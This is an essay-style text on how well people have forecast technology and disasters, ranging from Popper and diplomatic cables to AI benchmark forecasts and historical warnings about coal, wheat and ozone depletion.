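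Popper published a more formal proof in 1982 in *The Open Universe*, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The evolutionary biologist John Maynard Smith, who reviewed the book for the London Review of Books, thought it reasonable that no calculator can predict its own future with certainty. He also accepted Popper's point that tiny differences in starting conditions can lead to enormous differences later. But both arguments limit only exact prediction, and a rough prediction is often enough. In the early 20th century, some people foresaw television without knowing how to build a set. The head of a laboratory can expect about as many discoveries next year as this year without knowing what they will be.

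Popper did not think he had ruled out all social prediction. He wrote that his argument applied only so far as the growth of knowledge might influence events, and he had no objection to conditional predictions of the form "if X happens, Y will happen". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he thought astronomers predict the date of an eclipse by combining conditional predictions with the fact that the conditions hold. This works far ahead only in systems that are isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system, and a society is none of these. Popper also warned against treating a trend as a law, because a trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change. But he accepted that watching trends could be useful, and simple extrapolation of technological trends has often worked well.

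Suppose a city's engineers calculate that the reservoir will run dry in twelve years if water use keeps growing at its present rate and rainfall does not change. This prediction is consistent with Popper's argument. If someone discovers a cheaper way to desalinate seawater, one of the conditions behind the forecast will have changed, and the engineers can revise the forecast.

His argument is a stronger objection to estimates of how close a whole society is to collapse. Such an estimate has to include dangers from things nobody has invented yet, and nobody can list those dangers. Engineers avoid the problem by specifying the type of failure before they calculate a safety factor. A society can do the same for its water supply or its power grid, but a list of such margins will never cover every danger.

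Whether people can tell which events will matter also depends on how far ahead they need to see. Factories took about forty years from the first power stations to get large productivity gains from electricity, so the electric motor already existed when someone in 1900 tried to forecast the industry of the 1920s. People get less warning when a technology spreads faster.

A published forecast also adds to what people know. As McDonough points out, capitalists could read Marx, learn what was supposed to bring them down and change their practices to prevent it. A warning about a narrow safety margin may likewise turn out wrong because people acted on it, which would benefit everyone.

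### Two million diplomatic cables

Risi and colleagues tested how often people are right about what will matter, using 1,952,029 cables that passed between the US State Department and its posts abroad from 1973 to 1979. Most dealt with routine business, such as officials' travel schedules and embassy social functions. Decades later, professional historians selected 1,723 of the cables, or about 1 in 1,133, for *Foreign Relations of the United States*, the official record of American foreign policy.

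Nobody had asked the diplomats to rate the historical importance of their cables, so the researchers had to reconstruct a rating. Two historians who knew the period read hundreds of cables and chose 22 pieces of information attached to them, such as the level of secrecy and the handling instructions. They gave each a positive or negative weight, and a computer added up the weights for every cable. The label "Cherokee", which meant that a cable needed the attention of the president or the secretary of state, raised the cable's score, while a tag for administrative business lowered it. The researchers acknowledge that they chose the weights by judgment.

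The ratings did give some indication of which events would matter. Eight of the ten highest-scoring cables concerned the most important events of the period, including the Iranian Revolution and Vietnam's invasion of Cambodia.

To measure how good the ratings were, the researchers flagged every cable above a certain score and checked the flags against the historians' selection. Precision is the share of flagged cables that the historians selected. Recall is the share of selected cables that received a flag. A strict cut-off usually gives good precision but poor recall, and a lenient one does the opposite. The F1 score combines the two:

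F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. The researchers used the cut-off that gave the best F1, first in a sample with equal numbers of selected and unselected cables, and then in larger samples.

| Unselected cables for each selected one | Best F1 from contemporaries' ratings |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.33 |
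| 100 | 0.24 |
| 1,132 (all cables) | 0.05 |

The selected cables and their ratings were the same in every row. Only the number of unimportant cables changed.

The F1 of 0.05 in the full sample, although low, is more than twenty times the score from flagging every cable, which is about 0.002. In the balanced sample, flagging every cable would score about 0.67, and the ratings did modestly better. The highest-scoring cables were four percentage points more likely to be selected by the historians than the lowest-scoring ones. Scientific American described this link as weak, but the difference is about 45 times the average cable's 0.09% chance of selection.

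### Why rare things produce false alarms

The historians selected 168 of the 321,654 cables from 1979. With the best cut-off, the ratings flagged 770 cables, of which 17 were among those selected and 753 were false alarms. Matthew Connelly, a historian on the team, told Scientific American that he sees "a kind of narcissism of the present" in people's readiness to call things historic.

Overconfidence may be part of it, but most of the false alarms follow from arithmetic. The ratings flagged 10.1% of the selected cables and only 0.23% of the others, so a selected cable was about 43 times as likely to get a flag. The odds that a flagged cable is an important one are

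odds before the flag × (share of important cables flagged / share of unimportant cables flagged).

Before any flag, the odds that a cable was important were 1 to 1,914. A flag multiplied those odds by 43, to about 1 to 44, so roughly 98% of the flags were wrong. In a sample with equal numbers of important and unimportant cables, the odds would start at 1 to 1, and about 98% of flags would be right.

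The same arithmetic applies to warnings of disaster, such as a hypothetical sign that appears before 90% of collapses and in only 5% of cases where none follows.

| How common collapse is | Share of warnings that come before a collapse |
|---|---|
| 1 case in 2 | 95% |
| 1 case in 10 | 67% |
| 1 case in 100 | 15% |
| 1 case in 1,000 | 2% |

A researcher who tests the sign on ten societies that collapsed and ten that did not will get a result like the top row. A government that checks it every year will get a result like those much further down the table. It might still want to act on a warning that is right 15% of the time, since the danger is then fifteen times as high as usual. But it should expect most of its warnings to be false, even if the sign is as accurate as claimed.

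*The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2019) describes the start of conflict in a previously peaceful country as extremely hard to predict, though a warning would be most useful for prevention in such cases.

### What a trained model could and couldn't find

Risi and colleagues also built a rough imitation of the ideal chronicler. They trained a machine learning model on the cables of 1973–1978, labeled by whether the historians had selected them, and then used it to pick out the important cables of 1979. The model could use thousands of features, including each cable's subjects, and it learned how much weight to give each feature.

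| Cables from 1979 | Contemporaries' ratings | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged and selected by historians | 17 | 27 |
| Flagged but not selected | 753 | 173 |
| Selected but not flagged | 151 | 141 |
| Precision | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| Recall | 10% | 16% |

The model's F1 score was about four times as high as that of the ratings, mainly because the model raised far fewer false alarms. The two methods found mostly different cables and had only 3 correct flags in common. The ratings favoured secret and urgent cables, while the model gave more weight to a cable's subject. The model ranked a cable titled "Passing the Torch: Saddam Is Solidly In Charge" in the top 0.03%, although the sender had not marked it as urgent or restricted.

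Some of the model's 173 false alarms were hardly mistakes. Eighty-three dealt with the same subjects as its correct flags, and the historians may have picked a different cable about the same negotiations. Counting these 83 as correct would raise precision to 55% and F1 from 0.14 to 0.24.

The model still missed 141 of the 168 cables that the historians selected. Among these 168, the cable with the second-lowest score was an unclassified administrative message about a review of the department's policy against hiring gay people. No other cable in the volumes for those years was like it. Scholars now see it as part of an important moment in the history of gay rights. Its importance became clear only after society had changed, which is close to what Danto had in mind.

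Risi and colleagues conclude that Danto was right in substance, but add that their results contradict the idea that nothing about history can be predicted. They think a model tuned to miss as little as possible might find more than 80% of the selected cables, though with more false alarms. Historians would still have far fewer cables to read.

The test covers one ministry over seven years, and the comparison with the trained model uses only 1979. The test also treats the historians' selection as correct, though they probably did not read all the cables, and other historians might have chosen differently. If secrecy labels influenced the selection, the contemporaries' ratings look better than they should. The selection is also a record of foreign policy, so it is a poor guide to the importance of other developments, such as the first personal computers, which went on sale in the 1970s.

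A current language model would capture the meaning of the cables far better than the 2019 model, which reduced each text to a mixture of 500 topics. But its training data would include books and articles written since 1979 that describe how things turned out. A fair test would need either a model trained only on text written no later than the cables, or new documents and a wait of several decades.

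## How accurate technology forecasts have been

Popper's argument rules out exact prediction of new knowledge but not rough forecasts. To measure their accuracy, researchers have compared old forecasts with what happened. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, did this for predictions Americans made in that period. By the mid-1970s, fewer than half had come true or seemed to be coming true.

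General technical knowledge helped the forecasters slightly at most, and expertise in the specific field didn't help at all. People who expected things to stay as they were did about as well as people who expected change, so more scepticism about change would not have improved the record. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. Someone in 1900 could guess that cars would become cheap without guessing how they would change cities. This makes safety margins harder to judge, because a new technology widens or narrows them through its effects.

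### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts grade them. The grades ran from 1, for a remarkable prediction that had come true, through 3, for "not yet", to 5, for a prediction that made the judge wonder what Kahn and Wiener had been thinking. About 45 of the 100 forecasts received an average grade of 2 or better, which Albright counted as accurate.

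About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50% in every other field. In *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"* (Muehlhauser, 2016), the judges gave their best grades to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts to homes and many uses for lasers. They gave their worst to human hibernation, digging and mining with nuclear explosives, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

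Albright's explanation is that the cost of computing and communication was already falling steadily in 1967, while their capabilities were rising. A steady trend makes a forecast much less sensitive to mistakes. Suppose some use of computers would become affordable once computing cost a thousandth of what it did in 1967, which takes about ten halvings. The use would arrive in about 20 years if the cost halved every two years, and in about 30 if it halved every three. A forecaster who didn't know which rate was correct could still have rightly expected it before 2000. For hibernation, by contrast, no measured quantity was getting closer to success each year. Albright adds that falling costs can keep a trend going, since cheaper experiments let more people contribute inventions.

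Forecasters have difficulty knowing which trends will last. By 1967, airliners had also been getting faster for decades, yet today's fly no faster than those of the 1960s. Albright could pick out the trends that mattered because he was looking back after they had continued.

Kahn and Wiener were also far too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with about 90–95% of the estimates on their list, but only about 45% of the innovations on it happened. Muehlhauser considers a more charitable reading of their statement but rejects it because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That means chances between 17% and 83%, so they must have given the innovations on the main list chances above 83%.

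It is still hard to tell whether 45% is a poor result. As Muehlhauser points out, nobody asked other experts in 1967 to rate the same 100 items, so there is no baseline. Some forecasts, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit", were also so vague that the judges disagreed about whether they had come true.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Later studies avoided most of these problems by collecting numerical probabilities on precisely worded questions before anyone knew the answers. The largest study of threats to humanity among them is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics or other risks. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record on questions about the near future, usually in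 politics and economics.

Participants forecast in four stages, discussed their reasons with one another and could revise their numbers until 31 October, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The organisers rewarded accuracy, and also arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probabilities that each group had given to four AI results that then occurred:

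| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

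A single result of this kind would prove little, since about one in 43 events with a probability of 2.3% should happen. Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four events occurred, but that calculation wrongly assumes the events were independent. Faster improvement in language models would raise all four at once, so the table mostly reflects one large mistake about the pace of that improvement.

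Both groups, however, overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much and the experts 60 times.

In both fields, the experts expected more progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be due to chance.

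Neither group's typical member beat two very simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend.

### Were the questions too hard?

The forecasters may have done badly because the organisers chose hard questions. Questions with predictable answers are dull, so a tournament about the future of humanity might leave them out and understate how much people can foresee. This objection applies less to Albright's scoring, because Kahn and Wiener chose their own items, picking ones they thought very likely.

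Many of the tournament questions with known answers were easy to forecast with a simple "no change" rule, because they asked about unlikely events that then failed to happen or about quantities that change slowly. The simple rules' success is therefore partly due to the choice of questions, and it doesn't show that forecasters are unnecessary. The questions still left room for skill. A sample of educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile.

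Combining forecasts also helped a great deal. The participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's. If individual scores follow a bell curve, the median would have beaten about 84% of the participants. There was weak evidence that the median beat the "no change" rule, but no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

The median of several forecasts works well when their errors point in different directions. Suppose three people forecast scores of 30, 55 and 90. If the true score is 60, their errors average about 22 points, while the median is off by only 5. If the true score is 100, all three guessed too low and the median no longer helps. It is off by 45 points, while the individual errors average about 42. The tournament's AI forecasts had this problem, and no way of averaging them could have removed it entirely.

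### AI progress against later forecasts

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scores the forecasts of 421 survey respondents, mostly readers of AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030.

| Measure | Value when forecast | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
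|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
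| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The forecasts of revenue and public opinion were much further off than most of the benchmark forecasts. Participants could give a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of these ranges contained it, but for revenue only 58% did. The median forecaster gave just a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risks from medium to high, which it did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data to extrapolate from for real-world effects. Wise found that forecasts made a century earlier were also less accurate about the effects of technologies than about the technologies themselves.

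By 2026 even the benchmark forecasts were falling behind AI progress. Ajeya Cotra came third in the 2025 survey and now works at METR, which ran the trials with software developers. She published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that her software engineering forecasts already felt much too conservative.

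The Forecasting Research Institute runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which asks experts, superforecasters and the public about AI. One question used METR's time horizon, which is the length of the software tasks an AI system can complete at a given success rate. Task length is measured by how long a human expert takes. On 20 April 2026 the record was 1.5 hours at 80% success. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a measurement of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

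*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many such forecasts with 18 months of progress. Todd, a member of the panel, forecast in 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. Most of the panel forecast a lower score, but AI had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

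The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, around 2054. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the panel's first full report, gave a median expert forecast of a 60% chance that AI would solve one or substantially help solve one by 2040. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other open problems.

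Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months usually took six to eighteen. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress that the AI Futures Project published in 2025, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of that year, but the best actual score was 74.5%, according to the project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now. Todd chose which forecasts to compare, so his article is weaker evidence than a tournament with questions fixed in advance, but results on the panel's own questions support the same conclusion.

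### Which trend to extend

Many people underestimated AI, even though extending a trend is a hard forecasting method to beat. Todd explains this partly by the fact that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and early in 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster pace would continue. Todd therefore often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, which was too low because the faster pace continued.

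The other reason is that benchmark scores, which can't exceed 100%, often follow an S-curve, where steady progress multiplies the odds of solving a problem by a constant factor. If the odds double at each step, a score that starts at 2% goes to about 4%, 8%, 14%, 25%, 40%, 57% and 72%. Someone who saw only the first step and added two points each time would forecast 16% for the last one, while someone who saw the same step and doubled the odds each time would forecast 72%.

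The trend may also be speeding up because AI now helps to develop AI. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and on 5 November METR reported that AI development there, as measured by scores on well-specified tests, was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. However, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders can't check the estimate. Forecasters therefore have little public data for deciding whether to extrapolate the present rate or the acceleration.

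Long-range forecasts have also moved in one direction. AI Impacts has asked researchers four times when machines will have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answers were 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in December 2024, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). If researchers had used all the available evidence each time, the next revision should have been about as likely to be later as earlier. Three earlier dates in a row would then happen one time in eight, so the pattern only suggests that they did not use it all. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether researchers are learning from progress or following an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The latest answer, 18 years away, falls within that range.

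The wording of the question changes the forecast more than any of these revisions did. In the same survey, the forecast date for machines being able to take over every occupation was 2098, 56 years later than the date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people. A machine that could do every task that well could presumably do every job, and the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because invitations went to people who had published in academic venues, where those companies publish less than they used to.

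### Whose estimate of the danger to trust

Since nobody can wait until 2100 to learn who judged the danger correctly, the obvious alternative is to identify who forecasts nearer events well and give their long-range estimates more weight. The persuasion tournament's organisers hoped to do this. The choice of whom to trust matters because the estimates are so far apart. Hanania reports in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 1% or less, and another quarter put it at 25% or more.

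So far, short-run accuracy hasn't helped show whose long-run forecasts to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between participants' short-run accuracy and their estimates of long-run risks were all close to zero. The best forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the worst, so giving them more weight would barely change the overall estimate. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate at forecasting AI benchmarks as people who expected them later.

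Forecasting skill may still be useful for long-run questions. Thirty-eight questions measure skill poorly, and luck in the scores hides real relationships. If luck accounted for three quarters of the variation in scores, a true correlation of 0.2 would appear as 0.1, which is too small to distinguish from zero with 169 people.

The two sides may also have had little to disagree about in the short-run questions. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. If two people expect the same things by 2025 and different things by 2100, the events of 2025 cannot show which of them is right. Testing their views would require an early event on which they disagree.

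Specialists were more pessimistic than superforecasters, especially about AI, and after four months of discussion neither group had changed the other's views much. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more on questions about the distant future, where they would not soon be proved wrong.

Accurate short-run forecasts can still help, because estimates of danger depend on how fast AI improves. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts estimated the chance that, before 2100, AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median estimate was 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. If we accept those figures and ignore the cases in between, someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance should put the risk at 4%, and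 someone who gives it a 75% chance should put it at 8%. People can use benchmarks and time horizons to judge whether progress is slow or rapid, but these measures provide almost no check on the 2% and 10% estimates.

AI systems may soon make ordinary forecasting skill widely available. On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest, for the first time, and AIs also took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But the contest's questions resolve within months. Even superforecasters, in a 2015 study that the article cites, could predict events 300 days ahead only about as well as ordinary forecasters could predict events 60 days ahead.

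Estimating a safety margin also requires answering conditional questions, such as how likely a power grid is to fail if demand rises by a fifth. About a year ago, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones. Experts quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* think the systems still trail the top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a better test is under way.

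The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

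## Warnings of scarcity and harm, and why they are hard to score

Nobody can score a forecast for 2100 yet, but the dates of many older warnings have passed, and some of the most famous disasters they predicted never happened. Optimists treat this record as a reason to discount the next warning. Whether they are right depends on why each disaster didn't happen. The danger may never have been real, an invention may have removed it, or people may have heeded the warning and acted in time. In that last case the warning can be correct and useful, but someone who only compares predictions with outcomes would count it as a mistake.

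### Jevons and British coal

Coal had freed British industry from the limits of its land. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons asked how long cheap coal would last. Official output figures, which went back only to 1854, suggested that consumption was growing by about 3.5% a year, fast enough to double every 20 years. Jevons then projected that rate forward.

| Year | Jevons's calculation (million tons) | Actual British output (million tons) |
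|---|---|---|
| 1871 | 117.9 | 117.4 |
| 1881 | 166.3 | 154.2 |
| 1901 | 331.0 | 219.0 |
| 1911 | 466.9 | 271.9 |
| 1961 | 2,607.5 | 192 |

The actual figures come from FRED's historical data series *Coal Production for United Kingdom* and, for 1961, from Hansard (1978), the record of the British Parliament. The calculation was almost exactly right for ten years but nearly 14 times too high after a hundred years.

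Jevons gave the figure of 2.6 billion tons of coal a year to show that growth at 3.5% could not last; he did not expect Britain ever to burn that much. The geologist Edward Hull had estimated that Britain had 83 billion tons within 4,000 feet of the surface. This would have lasted nearly 1,000 years at the 1861 rate of consumption, but only about 104 years with 3.5% growth. Jevons saw that a better estimate of the reserve would make little difference. He wrote that half as much coal again would delay the peak of Britain's growth by perhaps one generation. At 3.5% growth, it would in fact make the coal last only about 12 years longer.

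He concluded that growth would slow noticeably within a century, and that coal might become expensive enough within a lifetime to damage British industry. He thought the country would then face "a sore pressure of population and a great exodus of our people". But he called the mines "literally inexhaustible", because the cost of digging deeper would stop people long before the coal ran out.

Growth did slow, and much sooner than Jevons's argument required. The economist A. W. Flux, who edited Jevons's work in 1906, put it at about 2% a year over the last quarter of the 19th century. Flux thought the earlier pace had been unusual because steam power was still replacing other kinds of power. Output peaked in 1913.

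Jevons had considered the ways Britain might escape and rejected each one. More efficient engines would make steam power cheaper, so people would use more of it and burn more coal in total, an argument now known as the Jevons paradox. Replacing coal with wood would take forests two and a half times the area of the United Kingdom, and a single large ironworks would need 1,000 windmills. Importing the coal would take about 1,200 ships the size of the *Great Eastern*, then the largest ship. His calculations were reasonable for the technology of 1865.

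Jevons was right that the growth of Britain's coal output would end, but the harm he expected did not follow. Monthly Review's *Capitalism and the Curse of Energy Efficiency* identifies his main mistake as equating industrial energy with coal, which left out petroleum and hydroelectric power. This can't be the whole explanation, because coal still supplied around 90% of Britain's energy in 1950, according to Our World in Data's *The death of UK coal in five charts* (2019). Britain mined a quarter less coal that year than at its 1913 peak, partly because it exported less, yet its people were considerably richer. So Jevons was also wrong to think that prosperity required ever more coal.

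Resilience's *Jevons’ coal question* (2011) argues that Jevons correctly foresaw the fate of British coal. He also predicted that other countries would overtake Britain, and the United States mined more coal than Britain from 1899. His record therefore depends on which of his statements one scores.

Many critics judged Jevons on statements he never made. One newspaper correspondent claimed that his figures implied a British population of 576 million in 1961, which he called "wholly without foundation". Flux complained that two Royal Commissions had read the table as a prophecy. In 1898 The Spectator wrote that Jevons had predicted a great world coal famine, although he had written about Britain and expected coal to become expensive rather than run out.

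### Crookes and the world's wheat

The Spectator brought up Jevons because it was reporting on another alarming speech. The chemist William Crookes, that year's president of the British Association for the Advancement of Science, had told its members that the civilised nations were in deadly peril of not having enough to eat. Crookes (1917) reprinted the address in *The Wheat Problem*.

Crookes counted 516.5 million "bread-eaters", mostly people in Europe or of European descent, up from 371 million in 1871. The wheat fields that supplied them yielded an average of 12.7 bushels an acre. He went through the exporting countries one at a time and concluded that farmers could add at most 100 million acres. At the same yield, the total harvest could reach 3,340 million bushels. If the number of bread-eaters kept growing as it had, they would need 3,357 million bushels in 1931.

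The predicted shortage for 1931 was therefore only half of one percent, and it would grow by about 330 million bushels over the next ten years. Crookes got his date by finding the year when two large and uncertain numbers crossed. If he had underestimated the possible harvest by a tenth, the shortage would have begun about ten years later.

Crookes called this a warning rather than a prophecy, and he named the remedy. Wheat needs nitrogen in a form it can absorb. With enough fertiliser, farmers could raise the average yield to 20 bushels an acre and meet the demand without any new land. But this would take 12 million tons of sodium nitrate a year, and Chile, the only large source, exported about 1.2 million. At the higher rate, its deposits might last four years. The air contains practically unlimited nitrogen, and Crookes told the meeting that "it is the chemist who must come to the rescue"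 by finding a way to "fix" it, that is, to combine it with other elements.

Crookes had an electrical method in mind, and a factory in Norway was using one within a few years. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber found a better method, making ammonia by passing nitrogen and hydrogen over a catalyst at high pressure. Carl Bosch turned this into an industrial process, and the first large plant opened in 1913, fifteen years after the speech. By common estimates, nearly half of the people alive today eat food grown with nitrogen fixed in factories.

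The famine Crookes forecast for 1931 never came, but Haber and Bosch probably had little to do with that. In his 1917 preface, Crookes complained that wheat yields had improved very little in twenty years. Farmers had instead found much more land than he thought possible. He had allowed Canada 12 million acres of wheat at most, and by the 1920s Canadian farmers were sowing more than 20 million. In 1931 the world had so much wheat that its price collapsed. Crookes was wrong about the land and the date, but right that the world would eventually need nitrogen from the air. That nitrogen helped overcome the limits of farmland, much as coal had removed the limit that land set in Malthus's theory of growth.

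It is also hard to judge how far his warning brought about the invention. Lord Rhondda, who ran Britain's food supply during the First World War, wrote in the book's introduction that Britain had done comparatively little about fixing nitrogen: "We lacked nothing but the foresight and the will." Germany had gone much further, especially after a naval blockade cut off its nitrate from Chile, but it needed fixed nitrogen for explosives as well as for food.

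### The ozone layer

Sherwood Rowland and Mario Molina, two chemists at the University of California, Irvine, gave the clearest example of a warning that people heeded. They warned about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), synthetic gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. In *Nobel Lecture in Chemistry*, Rowland (1995) recalled that they sent a draft of their first paper to the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen in the spring of 1974, and that Crutzen invited him to lecture in Stockholm.

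CFCs are so stable that almost nothing breaks them down near the ground. Over decades they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. These destroy ozone, the gas that shields the Earth's surface from most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet radiation, in two steps:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂
ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can begin again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

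The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that continued emissions would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered the estimate to 2–4%. A year later the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over its station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third. Times Higher Education's *Emission to kill* says the problem's severity was "much underestimated" until then. The models had left out reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds that form in the polar winter. These reactions turn harmless chlorine compounds into destructive ones.

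In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to halve production of the main CFCs. Measurements then confirmed that chlorine was causing the ozone hole, and governments tightened the treaty until rich countries ended nearly all production in 1996. The response lag, from the first warning to that date, was 22 years. Because CFCs last so long, the hole still forms every year and will probably not close until the 2060s.

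The warning about ozone loss may have been right even though the worst of the predicted damage did not happen. Scoring it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the Montreal Protocol. In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA ran a simulation of that case, in which two thirds of the world's ozone was gone by 2065. The result depends on a model, as any estimate of a prevented disaster must. But unlike most warnings, this one rests on reactions that chemists can measure in a laboratory and on a partial disaster that did occur.

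The ozone layer also had a safety margin that nobody had measured. Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel prize in chemistry with Rowland and Molina, discussed it in his lecture, *My Life with O3, NOx and Other YZOxs*. Bromine can replace chlorine in many industrial compounds, but each bromine atom destroys far more ozone. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is held in harmless compounds until polar clouds release it. Bromine escapes from its compounds much more easily, so it can destroy ozone without the clouds or the cold.

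Crutzen concluded that if industry had developed bromine compounds instead of CFCs, an ozone hole would have appeared everywhere and in every season during the 1970s. Chemists would probably have had neither the theory to explain it nor the instruments to study it properly. He thought humanity had been extremely lucky, because nobody before 1974 had considered what chlorine or bromine would do to the ozone layer.

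The engineers who introduced CFCs around 1930 wanted refrigerants that would not poison people or catch fire, and they had no ozone-related reason to choose chlorine over bromine. If they had used bromine, serious damage would have occurred before the 22-year response began. So the fact that people came through the CFC era safely is poor evidence that the safety margin was wide.

### Macaulay and the case for optimism

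Optimists have often been right. In 1830 the historian and politician Thomas Macaulay reviewed a gloomy book about industrial society by the poet Robert Southey. Macaulay asked why people who had seen only improvement in the past should expect only decline in the future. He admitted that he couldn't prove the pessimists wrong, but pointed out that earlier generations had also believed that their best days were over, "with just as much apparent reason", and had been mistaken.

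Macaulay then made his own forecast, which he expected many readers to think insane. He suggested that in 1930 fifty million people would live in the British Isles, better fed, clothed and housed than the English of his day, with machines in every house built on principles nobody had yet discovered. The population was about 49 million, and he was also right about the living standards and the machines. He was wrong to expect that all transport would be by rail and steam.

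His argument works well for gradual change, because whatever has driven improvement for a century will often keep driving it. It works less well for thresholds, since life can keep improving while the margin shrinks. Refrigerators, which were among the machines Macaulay foresaw, improved life for decades while their refrigerant was rising into the stratosphere.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

The economist Julian Simon gave a reason to expect improvement to continue. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, so people look for new deposits, recycle more, waste less and switch to substitutes. Simon thought these efforts would usually leave the material cheaper than before. The biologist Paul Ehrlich, who had predicted mass famines in *The Population Bomb* (1968), thought that a growing population would make resources more expensive.

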